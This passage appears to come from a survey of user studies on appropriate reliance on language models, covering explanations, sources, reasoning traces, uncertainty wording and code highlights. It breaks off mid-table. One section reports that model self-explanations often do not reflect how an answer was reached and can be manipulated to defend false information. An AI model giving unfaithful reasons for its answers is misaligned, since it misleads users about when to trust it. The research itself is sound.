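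In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also leaned towards the participant's own choice, so a cautious person tended to expect a cautious AI. He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect on average. They think the bias towards one's own choice will last longer, because people with different tastes will make different predictions about the same model, and these can't all be right. Participants who had used generative AI more were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices.

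## Experiments on explanations of generated answers

Even people who can't predict a language model's behavior well have to decide whether to use its answers. If each answer is either right or wrong, researchers can study that decision much as they did with classifiers. They save the model's responses in advance, and either use questions with two possible answers or have people judge whether the model's answer is correct.

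In the judge-advisor procedure, participants give their own answer before seeing the model's. Most of these experiments don't require this of everyone, so researchers can't calculate Schemmer and colleagues' ratios for taking and refusing advice. They can still compare how often people accept right and wrong answers with and without an explanation. An "explanation" here usually means reasons for the answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it.

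### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", an invented assistant whose text the researchers had taken from ChatGPT. Half the responses were wrong, half included a one-paragraph explanation, and half included three clickable sources. Every participant saw each of the eight possible combinations once.

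| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected. People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Many participants would have given the wrong answer even without Theta.

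Explanations multiplied the odds that people would accept a right answer by about 1.8 (p = 0.002). Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 4.6 percentage points, but Kim and colleagues report no separate test of that rise, and with 308 answers in each condition, it could be due to chance. They also report no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers, so the safest reading is that explanations made people more accepting in general, as Bansal and colleagues had found for classifiers. Overall accuracy rose slightly.

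Explanations had a much clearer effect on people's doubts. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, people's confidence in their final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. Theta never replied to follow-up questions in this experiment, but in a real conversation they are one of the main ways people discover mistakes.

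Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right answers by 6. The 6-point rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was (p = 0.002), so sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source ended up right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, and even they accepted 63% of the wrong answers. These results fit the maze experiments, where being able to check an answer helped only if checking was easy enough. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which users of commercial chatbots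 can't count on.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One gave the answer "yes" to the Brazil question, then listed Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). But the researchers had not planted the contradictions, which occurred on only three questions, so people might have doubted those answers anyway. People accepted 73% of wrong answers shown without an explanation, so a visible contradiction may do little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect.

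### Arguing one side or both

An earlier experiment (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*) found more harm from wrong explanations. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool one another with statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 read ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, gave a verdict and explained it in a short paragraph. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table shows how often each group judged claims correctly.

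| What people saw | When GPT-3.5's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| The passages | 79% | 54% |
| The verdict and its explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides, no verdict | 73% | 56% |

People with the explanation were about as accurate overall as people with the passages (74% and 73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the verdict was wrong, they accepted it 65% of the time and were less accurate than people who had no help.

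No group saw the verdict without the explanation, so the low figure of 35% may be mostly due to bad advice, which would have misled people with or without reasons. Kim and colleagues did include a condition without explanations, and found that adding them did little to increase acceptance of wrong answers.

For the last group, Si and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to argue both that each claim was true and that it was false. Compared with the one-sided explanation, this raised accuracy by 21 points where the verdict had been wrong (p = 0.009) and lowered it by 14 points where it had been right (p = 0.008). Here too, two things changed at once, because this group saw a second argument and was not shown a verdict.

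Participants' comments suggest that in 42% of cases they chose the side whose argument seemed stronger. In another 27%, both arguments supported the same conclusion, because GPT-3.5 could not or did not defend its assigned side. People who noticed that a one-sided explanation was wrong also tended to notice because it contradicted itself. A model that argues better would give fewer of these clues, so the benefit of two-sided explanations in 2023 may be partly due to the model's weakness.

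DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment on political headlines. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, they report that fact-checks from a language model can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

### Answers that people could not check

Some language models work through a problem step by step in a long reasoning trace before they answer. Commercial chatbots often show users only a summary of this trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared traces and summaries with other explanations for people who could not easily check the answer.

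The researchers recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. They wanted participants who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning trace is visible, and each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

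Each of the five conditions had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both that it might be correct and that it might be incorrect.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Wrong answers among those accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
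| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided arguments | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Acceptance of wrong answers can also be worked out from two other figures in the paper, accuracy and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected, and so

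$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = 1 - 2 \times \text{accuracy} + \text{recall}$$

For the answer alone, that is $1 - 2 \times 0.538 + 0.609$, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 58% for one-sided arguments, 55% for traces, 52% for summaries and 47% for two-sided arguments. These figures differ from the direct counts by a point or so because the paper's tables are slightly inconsistent. The trace raised acceptance of wrong answers by two points according to this calculation, but had no effect according to the direct counts.

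Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong (the fourth column of the table). By that measure, every kind of explanation lowered false trust from the 47.3% seen with the answer alone. Yet they call traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative" and say that both significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. With a trace, people accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and about the same share of the wrong ones, as expected if the explanations were informative. A footnote in the paper suggests that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell good answers from bad. But the other groups came from the same population, so if they were better at telling the difference, the explanations are the most likely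 cause.

People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone. The summaries had the same effect by smaller margins, although the paper describes two-sided arguments as the only condition that had it. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large with the trace (21.0 points) as with two-sided arguments (20.8).

None of these comparisons is precise. The paper's significance tests are all against two-sided arguments, so they don't test the claim that traces or one-sided arguments are more harmful than the answer alone. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, but with roughly 100 wrong answers per group, the margin of error is about 14 points.

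Two of the twelve tests on people's judgments were statistically significant. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided argument as with two-sided ones (p = 0.017), and the odds of a correct judgment were 0.72 times as high with the answer alone (p = 0.032). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for twelve tests. The experiment's best-supported finding is that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer when they see arguments for and against it than when they see only an argument in favour.

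On problems that participants said they could not solve, they judged 47% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 57% with two-sided arguments and 59% with the trace. If a larger study confirms this, it will count against a strict version of Fok and Weld's verification argument, since these participants could hardly have verified the answers. The hesitations and second attempts in a raw trace might lead a reader who can't follow the mathematics to doubt the answer. On problems that participants said they knew, however, they did better with the answer alone (80%) than with two-sided arguments (62%), although these figures probably come from few cases.

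### When the second side is worth adding

Both experiments with two-sided arguments found a trade-off against one-sided ones, and its value depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the model is right in a share $a$ of cases, that adding the other side lowers acceptance of right answers by $r$ points and of wrong answers by $w$ points, and that accepting a wrong answer costs $c$ times as much as rejecting a right one. The second side is worth adding if

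$$c\,(1-a)\,w > a\,r$$

| | $r$ | $w$ | If both mistakes cost the same, worth adding when the model is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (Si and colleagues) | 14 | 21 | 60% of the time |
| Science problems (Palod and colleagues) | 6.3 | 11.1 | 64% of the time |

If a model is right 90% of the time, accepting a wrong answer would have to be five or six times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for a drug dose but not for a trivia question. The calculation assumes that people would react to the arguments the same way whatever the model's accuracy, which neither experiment tested. The science experiment set its model to be wrong half the time, the condition in which two-sided arguments look most useful.

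In the science experiment, people accepted 57.3% of answers both with two-sided arguments and with the answer alone, but more of the answers they accepted with two-sided arguments were right. The arguments therefore did not simply make people suspicious of everything. It is unclear how people judged the answers better. In the paper's example, the case against a correct solution of an integral is mostly a list of mistakes that someone might have made, and it doesn't identify one that the model did make.

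### Whether the reasons are the model's real reasons

Recent evidence suggests that self-explanations often fail to describe what the model did. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached right answers after traces that made no sense to a reader, and in which a trace's correctness was only loosely related to the answer's. Kim and colleagues cite others in which explanations did not match the model's process, or could be manipulated to defend false information. People rarely seem to allow for this. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine took its explanations as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Palod and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones. In Palod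 and colleagues' own study, a second model wrote the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of R1's reasoning. Yet participants said 83% of the time that these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the actual traces. This matters for calibration because a model can give sensible reasons for an answer that came from a guess or a bias, and then the quality of the reasons is no guide to the quality of the answer. Such reasons may still help someone check that one answer, but not predict where the model will fail next.

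### Noticing flaws in the reasoning

Even a faithful explanation helps only if people notice its errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do in *Critical or Compliant?* by planting errors in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the chain of reasoning behind the verdict. Some chains were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a necessary step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

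| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest errors to notice. They were also the most common flaw when the researchers examined reasoning from six current models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains. Models asked to find the planted errors had the same difficulty as people. A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction because the reader has to know what should have been there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state, which would be a reasonable way to read an argument.

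People who missed a planted error gave nearly the same ratings as people who had read sound reasoning (4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust). Those who noticed one gave much lower ratings, 3.30 and 1.99. Park and colleagues do not claim that agreeing with a verdict makes people less attentive. People who disagree may also go looking for mistakes. Everyone had to answer the question about errors first, which probably made them more critical than they would normally be when reading a chatbot's reply. People also reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident.

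Agreeing less with flawed reasoning doesn't necessarily mean being better calibrated, because the researchers paired each kind of reasoning equally often with verdicts that matched the data set's label and verdicts that didn't. Someone who spotted every planted error and rejected every verdict that came with one would still have been right only half the time. Spotting errors is more useful for deciding whether to trust the system with similar cases in future, which is what the trust question was about. Because these were moral judgments, being "right" meant agreeing with a label that a thoughtful person might dispute.

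If long traces are hard to read critically, presenting them better might help. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned traces into interactive diagrams with a summary of each phase of the reasoning. In a study with 18 people, participants described the model's strategy more accurately and with less effort when they used the diagrams instead of the raw text. The study measured comprehension, workload and confidence, but not whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers. In the science experiment, the summaries were also easier to read than the full traces, but people judged answers slightly less accurately with them.

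### Experts who answer first

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) kept the full judge-advisor procedure and tested people who know the subject. They organized two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI systems. On bonus questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

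| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI answers, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AI answers | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is complementary performance by a wide margin. The teams did better than they would have by picking the right AI answer whenever there was one. In 5.5% of cases, they answered correctly even though neither they nor the AI systems had done so at first. With an open question, a wrong suggestion can still remind someone of the right answer. An expert can also recognize a correct name on sight and check it against the clues, which is the kind of easy verification Fok and Weld had in mind.

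Gor and colleagues report underreliance in 3.9% of cases and overreliance in 1.7%, and conclude that the teams erred mostly on the side of caution. But the overreliance figure is a share of all cases in which the team was initially right, including many where the AI systems agreed with the team and so could not have misled it. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams that were initially right abandoned their answer more than 10% of the time.

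Explanations seem to have played a small part in teams' decisions to revise their answers. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for each revision. Teams cited agreement between AI answers for 55% of revisions, their own knowledge for 35%, and explanations for 4%, though players may not have mentioned everything that influenced them. In a separate analysis, teams were more likely to adopt answers whose explanations contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. Understanding of the question and coherent reasoning in the explanation were better signs that an answer was correct. Of the strongest predictors, only the use of evidence from the question was linked both to correct answers and to the teams' choices. The researchers did not vary the explanations experimentally, so systems that wrote good ones may also have been better, or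 more persuasive, in other ways.

The tournaments also tested delegation. On another type of question, the first player to buzz in, human or AI, answered alone. A wrong answer could cost the team points, so teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active. Together these teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every result in advance.

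Teams muted at the best possible moment only 9% of the time and were late 73% of the time. This standard is harsh because even Guo, Wu and colleagues' ideal decision-maker would not know when an AI is about to be wrong. A team that waits for a few mistakes before muting a new teammate may be calibrating its trust sensibly, even though it loses points for each mistake.

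## Experiments on showing uncertainty in generated output

Showing people a classifier's confidence score helped them match their trust to its chance of being right, while explanations mostly did not. Language models also compute a probability for each token, but these probabilities measure how likely the wording of an answer is, and readers need to know whether the answer is true.

### The probability of a token and the truth of a claim

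Suppose the loan officer asks the chatbot how much Ana owes, and that it has four possible answers:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Ana owes £10,000" | 40% |
| "Her debt is £10,000" | 35% |
| "She has £10,000 of debt" | 15% |
| "Ana owes £12,000" | 10% |

No sentence has a probability above 40%, yet the chatbot gives the figure of £10,000 in 90% of runs. Longer texts make this mismatch worse, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole. The probabilities of single tokens are no better as a guide to uncertainty. A display that marked unlikely tokens would mark the word "Her", which has a probability of only 35%, although the word makes no claim that could be wrong.

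Adding up the probabilities of the wordings that mean the same thing gives 90%, which is closer to a confidence score. But it only measures how likely the chatbot is to give this figure for Ana's debt. If her application has a misprint and she really owes £15,000, all four answers are false.

For short answers, researchers can avoid the wording problem by using the language model as a classifier. With multiple-choice questions, they compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. With other short answers, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the score.

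### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Chatbots don't usually display such scores, so people have to judge answers from the text alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse people's judgments are as a result. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions, typically in two words.

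The calibration gap is the difference between the calibration error of people's estimates and that of the model's own scores. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measure this separation by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence $C$ than a randomly chosen wrong one:

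$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \mathbf{1}\,[\,C_i > C_j\,]$$

If two right answers have confidences of 90% and 60% and two wrong ones have 70% and 40%, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Assigning confidences at random gives an AUC of 0.5 on average.

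| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's score | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| **Calibration gap** | 0.160 | 0.137 | 0.024 |
| AUC, model's score | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| **Discrimination gap** | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.188 |

One gap can be small while the other is large. People's confidence was almost as well calibrated as GPT-4o's own scores, but they could barely tell which of its answers were right. The choice of questions may also explain part of the calibration gap. To get an even spread of confidence levels, the study included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85% on a broad sample to 63%, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident.

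In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths that expressed three degrees of doubt. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest kind, about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). They treated length as evidence of correctness even though the experiment varied it on purpose, so it carried no such information.

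Expressions of doubt had a strong effect. The researchers then simulated the effect of matching the wording to the model's score, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when the score was low. To do this, they kept only the responses where the wording already matched. People's AUC rose to 0.694 for GPT-3.5, 0.652 for PaLM 2 and 0.689 for GPT-4o, and their calibration error fell for all three models.

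This is encouraging, but no participant in the experiment used a system whose expressed uncertainty was matched to its scores. The researchers also picked the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data, although for GPT-3.5 the average over all cut-offs was still better than with ordinary explanations. Prompting a model to sound unsure can also change its answer. In one physics example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered A, but when it was prompted for a short, unsure explanation, its output included a made-up reason for doubt and gave D as the correct answer.

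Better calibration did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the score didn't help, because people who rightly doubted an answer still had to find a better one. Users of classifiers had the same problem when they and the classifier found the same cases hard.

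The quality of the model's confidence score also limits what any wording can convey. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), most published AUCs for realistic factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of its examples, a model that withheld enough doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also withhold more than half of its correct answers.

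### Wording that expresses doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of doubt on people who could look things up. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and showed most of them answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant in 2023, half of which were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

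| | AI, no doubt | First-person doubt | General doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Expressing doubt in the first person significantly lowered people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy, compared with expressing no doubt. Doubt expressed in general terms had no significant effect on either. Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective matters, but agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of wording. Within each group, the general phrase lowered agreement with the answers it was attached to more (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than the first-person phrase did (from 79.5% to 73.4%). First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again.

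The researchers had assigned expressions of doubt to answers at random, so the doubt did not show which answers were wrong. It probably raised accuracy by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. The people without AI nearly always searched, and they got the most questions right in the least time.

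Random doubt also did little harm in this experiment because half of the answers were wrong. A first-person phrase lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random first-person doubt does more harm than good once a system is right more than about 74% of the time. For general phrases, the threshold is about 57%. These estimates are rough, but a more accurate system would clearly need to express doubt mostly when it was wrong.

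Small changes of wording may matter as well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced by each of many phrases, in a simulated trivia task without real model outputs:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

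The order is sensible, so people can read these phrases as a rough scale. The 16-point difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is less convincing, because the reported rates are all multiples of 4%. That suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the difference would be only four judgments.

If expressing uncertainty works by making people check answers, its effect should depend on what they find. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study presented at a workshop in November 2025, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people trivia answers with a button that opened a source. Half of the sources supported the answer and half were unrelated. People opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure", and 30% of the time otherwise. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those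 with an unrelated one.

The increase in checking is large, though it comes from six people. The paper's other main result is much weaker. Doubt lowered acceptance by 10 points when the source was unrelated and by about 7 when it matched, a gap of two answers in 60. The figures also imply that when people had not opened the source, they accepted practically every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one. It is hard to see why acceptance would differ if they hadn't seen the sources. Sohn and colleagues treat rejecting an answer with an unrelated source as appropriate reliance, but they had made half of all the answers correct, and a correct answer can have an unrelated source.

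All of these experiments used questions with short answers. In a longer text, a phrase at the start applies to the whole text, so an officer who read "I'm not sure" at the top of a three-paragraph assessment of Ana could not tell from it that the problem is the invented bank rule in the second paragraph.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts of a program

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of highlighting generated code to show people where to look. One marked the tokens with the lowest generation probability, which is the probability the model gave each token as it wrote. The other marked the tokens a programmer was most likely to change.

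To find out what programmers change, the researchers had six people correct each of three flawed programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The researchers then highlighted any code that at least four of the six had edited. Thirty other programmers had up to ten minutes to fix each program. Each worked once without highlights and once with each kind of highlight, using a different program each time.

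| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | n/a | 74% | 35% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | n/a | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting by generation probability gave no measurable benefit. In one program that was supposed to write numbers in base 7, the only visible fault was an extra "0" at the end of every output. This method highlighted correct words such as "if", "else" and "return", which are points where a program could continue in several ways, like the "Her" in the chatbot's answer about Ana. The edit-based method highlighted only the "0".

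Programmers were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with highlights on low-probability tokens, though the difference in tests passed could be due to chance. The edit-based highlights also changed what people edited. Programmers left 35% of those tokens unchanged when they were highlighted, compared with 54% of the same tokens when they were not. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 74% and 77%, so people did not simply edit whatever was highlighted.

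However, the comparison favored the edit-based method because its highlights came from people who had already fixed the same programs, which made them close to an answer key. The experiment shows that programmers can use good highlights, but it did not test whether software could produce them for a new program. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general model on records of programmers' edits.

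Good highlights could also cause their own form of overreliance. Deleting the "0" made the base 7 program pass all the tests but left it wrong in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights stopped there, about the same share as in the other groups. They submitted sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes compared with 7.5 without highlights, but with so few people this is only weak evidence.

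Afterwards, the researchers showed the programmers other designs, including a single score for the whole program, the closest equivalent of a classifier's confidence score. Most disliked the single score, the least useful of the designs for finding a mistake, because a program with a score of 90% still has to be debugged and the score doesn't show where.

### Several answers side by side

Variation between runs can serve as a warning if people see more than one answer. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages contained the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others contained a wrong one, Germany.

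People thought less of the AI's abilities when its passages disagreed. In a statistical model that controlled for the number of correct passages, disagreement was also associated with higher scores on questions about the text. This association was significant for people who saw two passages but not for those who saw three. Lee and colleagues call these scores comprehension, but people who saw only wrong passages could understand them perfectly and still score badly. The scores therefore depend on both understanding the passages and finding the correct information.

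Participants answered the question before reading anything, so their changes of answer give a closer look at reliance. The table shows how many switched to the AI's answer, or to the majority answer when three passages disagreed.

| Passages | Started wrong, AI right | Started right, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 switched | 18 of 19 switched |
| Three that disagreed | 27 of 38 switched | 11 of 16 switched |

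In these figures, disagreement made people less ready to follow the AI, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, the rate of taking good advice fell from 0.95 to 0.71 and the rate of refusing bad advice rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The two rates add up to about 1 in both rows, as they would if people switched at random, so disagreement doesn't appear to have made people better at judging the advice. The groups are small, and the table leaves out people with two conflicting passages, who had no majority to follow.

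Participants could not search for information and knew little about the topic, so this result is less disappointing than it seems. When answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and people then have to find out which. Agreement is riskier because a system can repeat the same wrong answer, and nearly everyone in this study followed passages that agreed.

The method also depends on people noticing the right differences. Before the experiment, the researchers compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers and found five kinds of inconsistency, ranging from opposite conclusions to rewordings of the same facts, which were the most common. It is easy to see when two passages name different countries, but the officer comparing two long assessments of Ana would have to work out which of dozens of differences matter.

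### After a confident error

A bad uncertainty cue can cause harm that lasts beyond the answer it came with. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with a simulated AI. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw an invented question, the AI's answer and its confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the result.

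Some players saw the AI give wrong answers with confidence scores of 70% to 100% in rounds 11 to 15, after which it returned to normal. Their average bet afterwards was about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for players who never saw such errors, and they earned 4.0 cents per round instead of 5.2. Five right answers with very low confidence lowered bets less, though earnings still fell to 4.2 cents per round. In a variant with both trivia and mathematics questions, confident errors on one kind of question lowered bets on that kind by 0.9 cents and on the other by 0.5 cents.

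Players bet on their own judgment of whether the AI was right, so someone who was certain that it was wrong could also bet the full 10 cents. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI, but a smaller bet means that players felt less able to tell when it was right, which is arguably closer to what a confidence score is for. It was reasonable to bet less after five confident errors, since nobody had told the players that the fault was over. But the bets stayed low, which looks like miscalibration. In a further experiment, players who had seen five such errors judged the AI about as accurately as the others after round 40 (90% against 92%), but still bet 5.3 cents against 6.8.

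The simulated scores were far more informative than a language model's. In normal rounds, every answer with a score above 55% was right and every answer with a score below 45% was wrong, giving an AUC of about 0.96. Players had good reason to rely on such a score and to notice when it failed. With an AUC of 0.75, confident errors would occur regularly, and people might never rely on the score as much.

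### Scoring every token without a user study

Researchers can test part of an uncertainty cue without any participants. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, proposed a score for each token that a small model generates. It works in four steps:

1. A much larger "expert" model answers the same questions as the small one.
2. A token from the small model counts as correct if the expert has the same token at the same position.
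3. From the small model's internal activity, a calibrator learns to estimate the chance that a token is correct in this sense.
4. A classifier combines these estimates with ordinary token probabilities to predict whether the whole response is right.

The expert is needed only for training, so the finished detector can score a response from a single run. The researchers tested it on short programs, mathematics problems and medical multiple-choice questions. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right responses and the share of wrong responses that the classifier identifies. Guessing would give 50%. With all the indicators, the simpler of two classifiers scored 78% on programs and between 66% and 84% on the medical questions, depending on which of four models had answered them. In mathematics it scored 65% or 71%, depending on how the researchers had marked the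 solutions, but only about 50% when they trained it on one batch of problems and tested it on another. They attribute the fall to a different mix of right and wrong solutions in the second batch.

The second step brings back the wording problem. If the expert writes "Ana owes £10,000" and the small model writes "Her debt is £10,000", no token matches at its position, even though both sentences give the same amount. A low score therefore does not mean that a claim is doubtful, but the score may still be useful as one signal among several, which is how Ermilova and colleagues use it.

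These tests compare predictions with labels of right and wrong responses, so they don't measure how people would respond to a warning. Suppose a medical model is right 90% of the time and the detector correctly classifies 72% of its right answers and 72% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would flag about seven wrong ones and 25 right ones. People might check all 32, or learn within a day to ignore the flags. It's also unclear how people would respond to token scores displayed as highlights. It took an experiment with programmers to find that one plausible set of highlights didn't help them and another helped them work faster.

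## Studies of writing, coding, images and everyday use

In most experiments on generated answers, people accept or reject each answer as a whole. At work, they are more likely to keep one paragraph, correct a number in another and delete the rest. Outside the laboratory, researchers often don't know which parts people used or whether those parts were good, so they can't tell whether people's trust was calibrated.

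### Writing from a faulty draft

In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they act on advice, in a writing task. Thirty-four IBM employees wrote replies to eight questions about company rules on topics like parental leave and air travel. Companies use replies like these to train support chatbots. For each question, participants had a company document and a reply suggested by a language model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. Four of the suggestions were right, and the other four sounded plausible but did not match the document.

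Each participant had one of three aids in half of their tasks. One group had to write a reply before seeing the suggestion, much as in the classifier experiments. Another had to read the document first, and the third saw highlights on the passages that most resembled the suggestion. The researchers scored every final reply out of 6 for faithfulness to the document, accuracy and completeness, and judged whether it used any of the suggestion.

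| | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
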